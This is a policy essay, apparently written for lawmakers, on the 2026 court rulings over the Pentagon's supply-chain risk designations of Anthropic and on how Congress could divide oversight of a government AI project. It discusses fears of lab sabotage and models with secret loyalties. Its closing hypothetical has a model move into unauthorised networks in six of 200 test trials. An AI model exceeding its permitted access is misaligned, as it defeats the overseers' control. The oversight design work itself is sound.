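Anthropic had to challenge its two supply-chain risk designations in different courts. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the one under Title 10 of the U.S. Code. In her August 27 order, she found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision.

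Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The company gave evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested every new model first. Government lawyers offered no evidence against this, and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's. Their remaining argument was that they could not trust Anthropic, which might secretly sabotage a future version.

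Lin read the Title 10 statute's reference to sabotage by "an adversary" as covering covert acts, not an open refusal to accept contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He declared that no milder measure would work, but nothing showed that he had considered one, and he gave Congress no explanation. The company had no chance to answer the accusation before the ban took effect.

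Lin's most serious finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic first had to show that its public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the criticism. Its lawyers said that it would have designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk even if the company had refused quietly. But the Pentagon had accepted the same limits for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.

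Lin also compared officials' stated fear of sabotage with their actions: Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email saying that a deal was close, and the government's later interest in Mythos. The government gave no evidence to explain why it would work on Mythos with a suspected saboteur. Lin concluded that officials did not really fear sabotage.

Her ruling cancelled the Title 10 designation and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It did not require the Pentagon to buy anything from Anthropic. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to change suppliers, but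 a weaker reason to bar a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military.

### Why the appeals court upheld the other

The challenge to the Title 41 designation went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, three judges there refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

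Two of the judges also seemed doubtful of Anthropic's case when they heard arguments in May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's concern that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Those remarks would apply to every company's AI models, so if unpredictability is enough to make a product a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon could designate any lab it buys from.

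On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) describes the opinions in detail, though CCIA, a technology industry association, had backed Anthropic in the case. Katsas wrote for the majority that courts owe the Defense Department more deference on questions that involve national security assessments.

The main dispute was over what counts as a supply-chain risk. The Title 41 definition lists acts such as sabotaging a system, extracting data or otherwise manipulating it in order to "deny" or "disrupt" its operation. Anthropic said that all of these imply bad intent. The majority disagreed, holding that "manipulate" can just mean to operate or control something skilfully, and "deny" can mean to refuse. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a company that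 openly limits how the military may use its model could be a risk even if its motives were good.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused his contract terms, not because of its speech, as the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) puts it. Reuters reported that Katsas accepted Hegseth's concern that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail. That concern can be consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic had no remote switch, because a model could also fail if its training made it refuse an order.

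Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception, and that the majority's definition covers far more. Under that definition, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different threat.

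Henderson's warning about the consequences of the majority's reading is persuasive. Almost every software licence limits what the customer may do. Under that reading, the Pentagon can treat a refusal to remove such a limit as a security danger, and it can threaten to do so in any negotiation over AI. The majority's best defence is that the word "adversary" appears in the Title 10 definition but not in the Title 41 one, so Congress may have wanted Title 41 to reach further.

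### What the two rulings leave in force

Because of that difference in wording, each court could be right about its own statute. But they looked at the same officials and the same dispute and reached opposite conclusions about why Hegseth acted, so they cannot easily both be right about retaliation.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic under Title 41 but cannot enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and the line between the two is unclear. Simona Grossi, a law professor who supported Anthropic in Lin's court, told FedScoop that the government would have to explain how it could apply the surviving designation without violating Lin's injunction against the order that led to it. A contractor might now have to reconcile the rulings of two courts as well as the positions of two departments.

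Both rulings could still change. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) says the full court will probably agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. But three cases are a small sample, and courts of appeals rarely grant such requests.

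In the San Francisco case, the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction of March 26 but did not ask for an emergency suspension of it. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal the August ruling too. If the appeals court in California agreed with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit did not, the Supreme Court would have a strong reason to take the case.

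### When disagreement between agencies becomes evidence

Lin's ruling suggests that a lab can use one agency's behaviour to discredit another's reasons, but only if the government's sincerity matters legally. Lin had to decide whether security was the real motive, so sincerity mattered in her court, but it matters much less under the D.C. Circuit's definition of risk. It might also be reasonable both for the NSA to want Mythos for finding software flaws and for Hegseth to worry that Claude's limits would obstruct a weapons programme.

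The weight of a contradiction also depends on who it comes from. Michael's email is the most damaging evidence because he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat two days earlier. The NSA's use of Mythos is also fairly strong evidence because the agency is part of Hegseth's department, though it may have disagreed with him. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's friendly remarks in September would prove little about what Hegseth believed in March.

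A lab may also struggle to get such evidence before a judge. When a court reviews an agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, it normally considers only the material the agency had at the time. Lin admitted Michael's email as an exception because the official record already suggested that the stated reasons were a pretext. Courts usually allow more outside evidence for constitutional claims, so a lab that wants to rely on an agency's later conduct has good reason to include such a claim.

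Government lawyers will presumably learn from this case. An agency that asks for an exception to a ban now risks weakening the ban in court, so other officials may press it to drop the request or keep it secret. A government could then look more united in its documents than it is, and a lab may never learn about a disagreement recorded only in classified files.

### Months for a ruling, days for an order

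The table gives times in days from each government action. The steel seizure shows how fast the courts can act when a case is urgent and the facts are clear.

| Government action | First order to block it | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Truman's seizure of the steel mills, April 8, 1952 | 21 days, though an appeals court suspended it a day later | 55 days: unlawful |
| Title 10 designation, March 3, 2026 | 23 days | 177 days: unlawful |
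| Title 41 designation, March 3, 2026 | None; the court refused after 36 days | 206 days: lawful |
| Commerce's export order, June 12, 2026 | None known | None known; Commerce lifted it after 18 days |

The D.C. Circuit took nearly seven months even though it had agreed to expedite the case. After the May hearing, it asked for more briefs and then combined the case with a second petition from Anthropic. The last brief arrived in August. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), the company received notice of the designation on March 4 but did not see the determination, with the government's reasons, until March 19, ten days after it sued.

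Lin's temporary injunction came 17 days after Anthropic filed, which shows how much faster early relief can be. Even that might have been too slow for the export order. If the company had sued on Monday, June 15, and won an injunction equally fast, it would have come on July 2, two days after Commerce gave way. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order sooner, sometimes within a day. But before hearing any evidence, few judges would readily restore public access to a model that the government said could help attackers.

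Delay in court usually helps whichever side can act first. Judge Lin's injunction protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors, but the Pentagon had largely replaced Claude before her final ruling.

### Whether a court could have reviewed the export order

No court appears to have ruled on Commerce's order of June 12. Anthropic would have faced a short deadline, and to win a challenge it would have had to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. It could not simply have argued that the order was unreasonable, as it did about the Title 10 designation, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act.

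Rozenshtein thought the order, unlike the designation, had a plausible legal basis. Users never receive the model's weights, but export law might also cover dangerous answers, such as code for a cyberattack, if those answers count as controlled technology. To justify cutting off every foreign user, however, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block such answers. Anthropic said that the flaw was narrow and that other public models had similar weaknesses. A judge would have had to settle this technical dispute, and the executive could expect considerable deference on it.

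A constitutional claim might have had a better chance. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which led some to suspect that the government was targeting the company. Evidence of similar flaws in a competitor's model would have supported a claim of retaliation. But Commerce had not published the order or its reasons, so customers who lost access could not easily judge whether to sue.

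People have also challenged export controls on free speech grounds. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued in 1995 over rules that stopped him from publishing encryption code. An appeals panel ruled for him in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. A similar case might eventually establish a useful principle for AI labs, but far too late to help a company that needs its product back within a month.

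After Commerce lifted the order, its lawyers could have said there was nothing left to decide, but courts do not always accept this argument. Lin noted that a lawsuit does not end when an official voluntarily stops a practice, unless it is "absolutely clear" that the conduct will not recur. Anthropic could have argued that Commerce might send another letter at any time. Anthropic's managers may reasonably have preferred good relations with the department to a ruling about an order that no longer applied.

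### When the lab agrees with the faction

Lin had a case to hear because Anthropic refused. If a lab instead agreed to build a secret surveillance system for a small group of officials who had hidden it from the rest of the government, the lab would be getting paid and would have no injury to sue over. The people under surveillance would be injured, but after *Clapper* they would need to show that the secret system had targeted them or was about to.

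In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled that the NSA's post-2001 surveillance programme was unconstitutional. The next year an appeals court dismissed the case by two votes to one because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had intercepted their calls. The companies that had helped the NSA were in a position to know whose calls it was collecting, but they had chosen to cooperate.

Others who might sue the officials or the lab also face obstacles. Individual members of Congress generally lack standing to sue over a loss of legislative power (*Raines v. Byrd*, 1997). A rival lab can challenge a contract it wanted to win, but only if it learns that the contract exists. An employee fired for objecting may be able to sue over the dismissal, but a judge could restore the job without deciding whether the project was lawful.

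A lab that agrees to a government project and later changes its mind may be unable to sue. In *Totten v. United States* (1876), the estate of a man who said President Lincoln had hired him as a spy sued for his unpaid wages. The Supreme Court refused to hear the claim because a trial would expose a contract that both sides had agreed to keep secret. The same rule might block a suit by an AI lab that had agreed to hide its whole arrangement with the government, though a lab with a publicly acknowledged contract would be in a better position.

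A prosecutor can bring a criminal case without an injured party, but federal prosecutors work for the president. Even Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel in the Iran-Contra affair, had to drop the central conspiracy charge against Oliver North in 1989 because the administration would not release classified evidence needed for the trial.

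## Choosing how to divide authority over the project

Courts can do little when a lab and a faction are content with each other and nobody else knows enough to sue. Congress would therefore do better to decide who holds which powers before a project starts, while it can still attach conditions to the funding. It could put one agency in charge, create a board that must agree to decisions, or split buying, testing and enforcement between agencies. It could also require two offices to approve dangerous steps, or guarantee Congress and the courts access to information and to comparable AI tools. Real governments mix these arrangements, but their effects are easier to see one at a time.

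### One lead agency

A law can name one lead agency and let only that agency sign contracts with the lab, give it instructions and test its models. Other offices then bring their requests to the lead agency. If the NSA wants a model patched tonight and a commander wants it left unchanged, the lead agency decides and the lab gets one order. Decisions are quick, and Congress knows which agency is responsible for a bad one.

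A lead agency is the best way to prevent contradictory orders, provided it is the only channel for orders to the lab. Naming one would not have stopped the Commerce Department from sending Anthropic its export letter in June 2026, because Commerce's power came from a separate statute. Congress would have to amend such statutes or make other departments consult the lead agency before using them. A single channel also gives the lab fewer offices to play off against each other. But it makes capture easier, because a faction needs to control only one office.

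The Atomic Energy Commission is the best American example. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave five civilian commissioners control of the country's nuclear material, weapons plants and bombs. Contractors still ran the laboratories, as they had for the Army. The armed forces got a Military Liaison Committee, which the Commission had to consult on anything the committee thought relevant to military uses. The committee could not give orders to the Commission or its contractors, but it could take objections to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could appeal to the president.

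Under this arrangement, disagreements went to the president instead of the contractors. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the bombs, and the Commission objected. President Truman heard both sides and ruled for the Commission, so no laboratory had to choose whom to obey. But Truman transferred a few bombs to the Air Force during the Korean War, and by the late 1960s the military held the finished stockpile. A lead agency can gradually lose a power to its most important customer without Congress repealing anything.

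The appeal procedure applied to officials but not contractors, so it did not stop Edward Teller from bypassing the Commission to get a second weapons laboratory. A lead agency for AI would face the same problem unless it knew whom the lab was lobbying.

### A joint board that must agree

The offices on a joint board form a collective principal, which means they must agree on an instruction before the lab receives it. The lab gets a single order, though it may arrive late. To control the lab's instructions, a faction needs enough votes on the board rather than one friendly official. The board works only if its members stop dealing with the lab separately.

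The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs US spy satellites, shows how agencies can keep competing even when one appears to be in the lead. The Defense Department and the CIA set it up in 1961 with two directors, one from the Air Force and one from the CIA. The next year it got a single director, who was also an Air Force official. But the CIA kept its own engineers and its own contracts for the cameras on Corona, the first successful US spy satellite, while the Air Force handled the rockets and launches. This split let each agency start its own design for the next satellite.

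In 1964 the CIA hired the camera maker Itek to design a camera for a proposed satellite called Fulcrum. Itek was also studying a rival design for the NRO's director. The CIA wanted the Fulcrum camera to scan a very wide strip of ground, which Itek's engineers thought made the design needlessly difficult. In February 1965 Itek told the CIA that it would stop work on Fulcrum. CIA officials were furious and suspected that the NRO's director had encouraged Itek to leave, but nobody proved it.

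The disagreement between its two customers at least made it easier for Itek to walk out and escape a demand, but the company gained little. Perkin-Elmer, a competitor, took over the work and built the main camera for Hexagon, the satellite that grew out of Fulcrum. The CIA kept its programme because a second company could do the job, which is a good argument for buying from more than one AI lab.

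In August 1965 the Defense Department and the CIA agreed to an executive committee of the deputy defense secretary, the CIA director and the president's science adviser. The NRO's director attended but had no vote, and the defense secretary made the final decisions. The CIA took charge of Hexagon's camera and the Air Force took charge of most of the rest. The two agencies kept competing, but the worst of the fight over who directed the contractors had ended. The committee seems to have helped because it divided the work as well as voting on it.

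Shared control did not make the NRO open to outsiders. In 1995, long after the committee had gone, it emerged that the office had accumulated more than $1 billion in unspent money without properly informing Congress. Two agencies that share a secret programme may watch each other closely and still keep everyone else uninformed.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts whose decisions would bind a national AI project. The board would vote before the project trained a large model, after the first stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and before the model got access to new systems or data. The technical team would have to use evidence to argue that the next step was safe, and approval would need a supermajority.

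One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has five seats, at most three of them held by members of one party. With a simple majority, those three could approve a step alone. If approval needed four votes, at least one would have to come from outside their party. The threshold should stay at four even when seats are empty, or a president could lower it by leaving seats vacant.

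After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president could probably fire members of such a board at will. Their votes would still slow him down, because he would have to dismiss them publicly and get the Senate to confirm replacements.

### Separate agencies for buying, testing and enforcement

A third arrangement gives each job to a different agency. The Pentagon might buy models, CAISI might test them, and a regulator might punish labs that break the rules. CAISI would then have no operation or contract of its own to protect when it tested a model.

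Congress separated the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation for this reason. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission encouraged companies to build reactors and also decided whether they were safe. In 1971 a federal appeals court found that the Commission had failed to take environmental law seriously when licensing reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished the Commission and gave its research and weapons work to one agency and its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

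Dividing authority among several agencies protects fairly well against capture, because a faction would need to control several of them. It protects poorly against contradictory orders, because each agency can set its own conditions. It also gives the lab more work. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that overlapping agencies raised contractors' compliance costs in Chinese public-private partnerships. Li (2019) argues that whoever sits above competing regulators should police and coordinate them instead of trusting competition to work as it does between companies. In the US executive branch, that person is the president, who often failed to police or coordinate the agencies in 2026.

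Agencies with separate jobs can still end up examining the same thing. The political scientist Martin Landau made an argument in 1969 that bears on whether this overlap is wasteful.

### Landau's case for duplication and Ting's reply

Landau defended duplication, which administrative reformers usually treat as waste, with an idea from engineering. A machine with spare parts can be more reliable than any of its parts. Suppose a safety review has five steps, each done correctly 95 percent of the time, and one mistake spoils the result. The review succeeds 77 percent of the time. If two independent offices do each step and either can catch the other's mistake, each step succeeds 99.75 percent of the time and the whole review about 99 percent. Landau thought the US Constitution, with its two chambers and its state and federal governments, worked partly in this way.

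A backup must be able to work when the first part fails, and the two must not fail for the same reason. Independent overseers meet the second condition if they have their own sources rather than a shared briefing. Unlike a machine part, though, an office can decide to work less hard when it knows it has a backup.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) models a political principal who chooses how many agencies to give a task. The agencies have their own goals and decide how much effort to make. Ting finds that duplication can help a principal whose goals differ from the agencies', but helps less if even one agency wants much the same as the principal. In that case, several agencies may do worse than one. The principal may also not need a duplicate if it can take the task away from an agency that fails.

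A simpler example shows why. An office is looking for a dangerous flaw in a model. It values the discovery at v, whoever makes it, and chooses its chance of success, e, at a cost of ½e². Alone, it chooses e = v. If a second office is also looking, the first office's work matters only when the second fails, so it chooses e = v(1 − e′), where e′ is the second office's chance of success. If both offices value the discovery at v, each chooses v/(1 + v).

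| How much each office cares (v) | One office finds the flaw | Each of two offices finds it | At least one of the two finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 23% | 41% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 38% | 61% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 44% | 69% |

A second testing office helps if both offices are half-hearted, but if both care a great deal, each relaxes so much that together they do worse than one would alone. The second office goes from helping to hurting at a v of about 0.62. A government with one dedicated testing office should think carefully before adding another with the same job. It would do better to give the second office a different kind of test, or to let the dedicated office replace one that nobody trusts.

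### Two approvals for dangerous steps

A law could list a few dangerous steps and require two offices to approve each one, which would avoid duplicating all the work. The list might include letting a model act on military networks without supervision, removing a safeguard, or using a model to train its successor. US forces apply a similar rule to nuclear weapons, which nobody may handle alone.

Unlike an arrangement with two testers, this one requires both offices to approve. Suppose each office approves 10 percent of dangerous steps and blocks 10 percent of safe ones. If their mistakes are independent, together they approve only 1 percent of dangerous steps but block 19 percent of safe ones. The increase in blocked safe steps is a good reason to keep the list short.

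The rule also has the problem in Ting's model. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review* describes how reviewers who expect somebody else to catch a mistake sometimes pay little attention, so several of them can make worse decisions than one. In the example, if both offices became less careful and each wrongly approved 35 percent of dangerous steps, the pair would wrongly approve 12 percent, more than one careful office would. Each office should therefore have to write its own findings before it sees the other's.

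Requiring two approvals is the best protection against a lab playing the offices off against each other, because a lab that one office has refused gains nothing by going to the other. It also works fairly well against contradictory orders. When the offices disagree, the lab waits, although it may still get conflicting demands about anything not on the list of decisions that need both approvals. A faction that wanted to take over the project would have to control both offices or persuade people that its actions were not on the list.

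The Constitution makes it hard to find an independent second office. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law, and in 1986 that Congress cannot give executive powers to an official it can remove. A congressional committee therefore could not hold the second approval. Both approving offices would have to be in the executive branch, where the president could replace their leaders.

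### Guaranteed access for Congress and the courts

The last arrangement leaves the executive to give the orders but guarantees that Congress and the courts can find out what the project is doing. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the closest precedent. It had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of them from the same party. The Atomic Energy Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members did not have to know what to ask. The Defense Department later had the same duty for its atomic work.

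The committee could also send bills to both chambers, which no other joint committee could do, and by the mid-1960s it reviewed the Commission's whole budget every year. In their 1963 study *Government of the Atom*, Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal thought the committee was probably the most powerful congressional committee in the country's history. This supports Gibson's argument that Congress is stronger when it concentrates oversight in one place. The committee's members knew the subject, served for years and could speak for both chambers.

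However, the committee became enthusiastic about the technology it oversaw. It supported a nuclear-powered aircraft on which the government spent about $1 billion before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. Members of Congress who doubted the safety of reactors could not turn to a rival committee with equal knowledge, and some of the most effective challenges came from courts and outside scientists. Congress abolished the committee in 1977. A single well-informed overseer can be poor at questioning a policy it likes, even if it is good at stopping a secret faction.

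Several Democrats want a new congressional committee for AI. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan Senate select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In a November letter, Senator John Hickenlooper suggested one with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). The Center for American Progress prefers a joint committee of both chambers (*A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*). Senate Democrats are still debating how to proceed (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

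Hickenlooper's committee would complement the existing ones, so Congress would have one more overseer. Clinton, Lewis and Selin's survey suggests that adding overseers may weaken Congress against the White House. The committee could still be worthwhile if it hired engineers and shared what they found. A joint committee with sole authority would bargain better, but if its members became uncritical supporters of AI, nobody else would be well placed to object. The safer choice is probably one committee with a right to all the facts and a duty to share them with the committees that control spending and defense.

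Congress needs both information and people who can interpret it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which new technology forces agencies to become more sophisticated and so harder for judges and legislators to understand. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate majority and minority staffs, some shared nonpartisan staff, and secure computers on which members could try out a proposed system. It argues that Congress should not depend on CAISI, which belongs to the executive.

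Such an office would need a model about as capable as the project's own to search the project's records and test its claims. It should run that model on computers that Congress controls. It should also have a model from a different lab, because a copy of the project's model would share any secret loyalty trained into the original.

Courts could get similar help. Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside advisers, including technical experts. Congress could also require officials to get a judge's approval before certain domestic uses of AI, as they already must for much domestic surveillance. A judge could then review a secret system without waiting for an injured person to discover it.

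Guaranteed access does not directly address contradictory orders. It makes it easier to detect a lab secretly playing parts of the state against each other, but it also gives the lab more people to complain to. Of the five options, it protects best against capture, if the overseers get records directly from the project's computers and not just from its leaders.

### How the five compare

These scores are judgments based on the histories and models, and a badly written law could lower any of them.

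| Arrangement | Contradictory orders | Playing off | Capture by a faction | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lead agency | Good | Good, if other offices stop dealing with the lab | Poor | Nobody else can easily correct it |
| Joint board | Good | Fair | Fair | Slow, and members may go around it |
| Separate agencies | Poor | Fair | Fair to good | More work for the lab |
| Two approvals | Fair | Good, for listed steps | Good, if the offices are independent | Blocks more safe steps |
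| Guaranteed access | No direct effect | Mixed | Good | Leaks, and overseers may become enthusiasts |

No arrangement does well on everything, but combining some of them can offset their weaknesses. One agency could handle ordinary contracts and instructions, a separate testing office could join it in approving a short list of dangerous steps, and Congress could be guaranteed access to both. That would keep most of the speed of a single lead agency while making it harder to capture. This arrangement resembles the Atomic Energy Commission and its Joint Committee, but adds a tester that neither builds nor uses the models. A joint board would be better if several agencies each had a strong claim to run the project and none would accept another as its leader, as with the CIA and the Air Force.

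### Who would hold each power under current proposals

Many proposals would give powers to "the government" without specifying which part of it should hold them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for the government to be able to block dangerous models and for labs to share security details with "a designated agency". Whether that agency is CAISI, the NSA or the Pentagon matters a great deal in practice.

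Anthropic's chief executive went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws on risk assessments, testing, evaluators inside the labs, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and the general pace of AI development. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports that government agencies or outside organisations they license would do the testing. The government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run, but only through a "well-defined administrative process". After the events of June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want that condition. It would also help other labs and the public, since a written process leaves a record that a court can review.

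According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Amodei wants a "qualified agency" to judge whether a model is too capable for its safeguards, which Parekh compares to issuing a licence to train. An agency with that power could stop a lab more completely than any office did in 2026. If the Pentagon, the lab's largest military customer, held the power, it could threaten to block the lab's commercial models during a contract dispute. Giving the power to a civilian tester would prevent the Pentagon from making that threat alone. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, so a lab could have to satisfy state regulators as well. Parekh notes that the plan OpenAI's leaders published the same day names no government role.

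Hastings-Woodhouse is much more specific. Any member of the technical staff could briefly stop a training run, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt. The board would decide whether to resume. A special inspector general might audit the project's safety work.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, leaving its strategic use to other officials. This keeps a few experts from running foreign policy, but a model that reliably obeyed one official and never malfunctioned might pass every safety check. She says concentration of power is beyond the scope of her paper, so someone else would have to control who may use the finished system and for what.

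O'Keefe's plan addresses that gap. Congress would ban the executive from using certain kinds of AI for its most easily abused functions, which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use AI for one of these, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal naming the system, its users, its safeguards and its permitted changes. Congress could then allow it by passing an ordinary law. Officials who knowingly ignored the ban and companies that helped them would face penalties.

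| Power | Hastings-Woodhouse | Amodei | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and pay the lab | The executive | Outside his five principles | The executive, with money from Congress |
| Test the model | Project staff, with separate risk and audit teams | Agencies or organisations they license | The executive and outside evaluators, with Congress's own experts checking |
| Stop a dangerous step | Staff briefly; the president; the board | The government, through a set process | Congress, by not passing a law |
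| Decide what the model is used for | Officials outside the board | Outside his five principles | Congress and the president, for the banned uses |

The ban would strengthen Congress's bargaining position, as annual funding does. It would also give a lab a clear legal reason to refuse a secret request. But Congress would have to pass the ban first, probably over a president's objections. O'Keefe admits that critics will doubt whether a gridlocked Congress can judge technical proposals, and voting on each one could take months.

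A weak default can undo a proposal that looks strict. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a plan under which CAISI must evaluate each new model but cannot block one, and the developer can go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute points out that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. CAISI is small enough that it might well miss the deadline if several labs released models in the same month.

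### A disputed deployment

Suppose Congress has adopted the two-approval rule, and the Pentagon wants to let a new model attack foreign computer networks without a person approving each action. This is on the list of dangerous steps, so both the Pentagon and an independent testing office must sign. If either refuses or misses its deadline, the deployment is on hold.

1. On day 1, the Pentagon files a request that names the exact version of the model, the networks it may enter and the people who can shut it down. The lab gives both offices the same technical file, so it cannot tell them different things.
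2. By day 7, each office has run its own tests and written down its findings. The testing office let the model work on copies of the networks 200 times. In six of those trials, or 3 percent, the model moved into a network it had no permission to enter.
3. On day 8, the Pentagon signs and the testing office refuses. The Pentagon says that human hackers make the same mistake about as often. The lab has one clear instruction, which is to wait.
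4. On day 9, the lab offers a narrower version that can reach only three networks and shuts down if it tries to leave them. The offer goes to both offices and into a record that Congress's staff can read.
5. By day 12, the testing office has run another 200 trials without an escape. This does not prove that the risk is zero. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent.
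6. On day 13, both offices approve the narrower version for 60 days. The lab checks both signatures before it turns on the new powers.

Under the rule, it took 12 days to reach a safer deployment that covers fewer networks. If an attack had been expected on day 5, that delay might have been unacceptable. In an emergency, the law could let the president approve a step on his own for perhaps 30 days, if he signed the order himself and sent it to Congress with the testing office's objections. Congress's own experts could then repeat the tests, and members could refuse to extend the approval.

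The lab could ask a friendly White House aide to press the testing office for a signature. This might succeed, but the office would have to explain in writing why it had changed its mind without new evidence. A faction could also call the operation a "test" to avoid the rule, so the law should say that anything touching a real foreign network counts as a deployment.

The hardest case is a president who fires the head of the testing office on day 9 and appoints somebody who signs on day 10. The president would then control both approvals, and the lab could not easily refuse, because both signatures would be genuine. But the six escapes would already be in a record that the new head could not delete, and Congress would have that record before its next vote on Pentagon funding.
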